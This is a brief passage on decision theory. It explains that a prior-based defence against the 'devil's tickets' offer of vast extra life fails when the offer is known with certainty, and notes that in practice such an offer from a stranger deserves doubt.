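The defence also has a gap, which its supporters acknowledge, because a prior can only affect probabilities that are open to doubt. If the dying person knows for certain that the devil's tickets work as described, the penalty does not apply, and a person who maximizes expected years of life will still make all 50,000 exchanges. In practice, there is plenty of reason to doubt a stranger who offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life.
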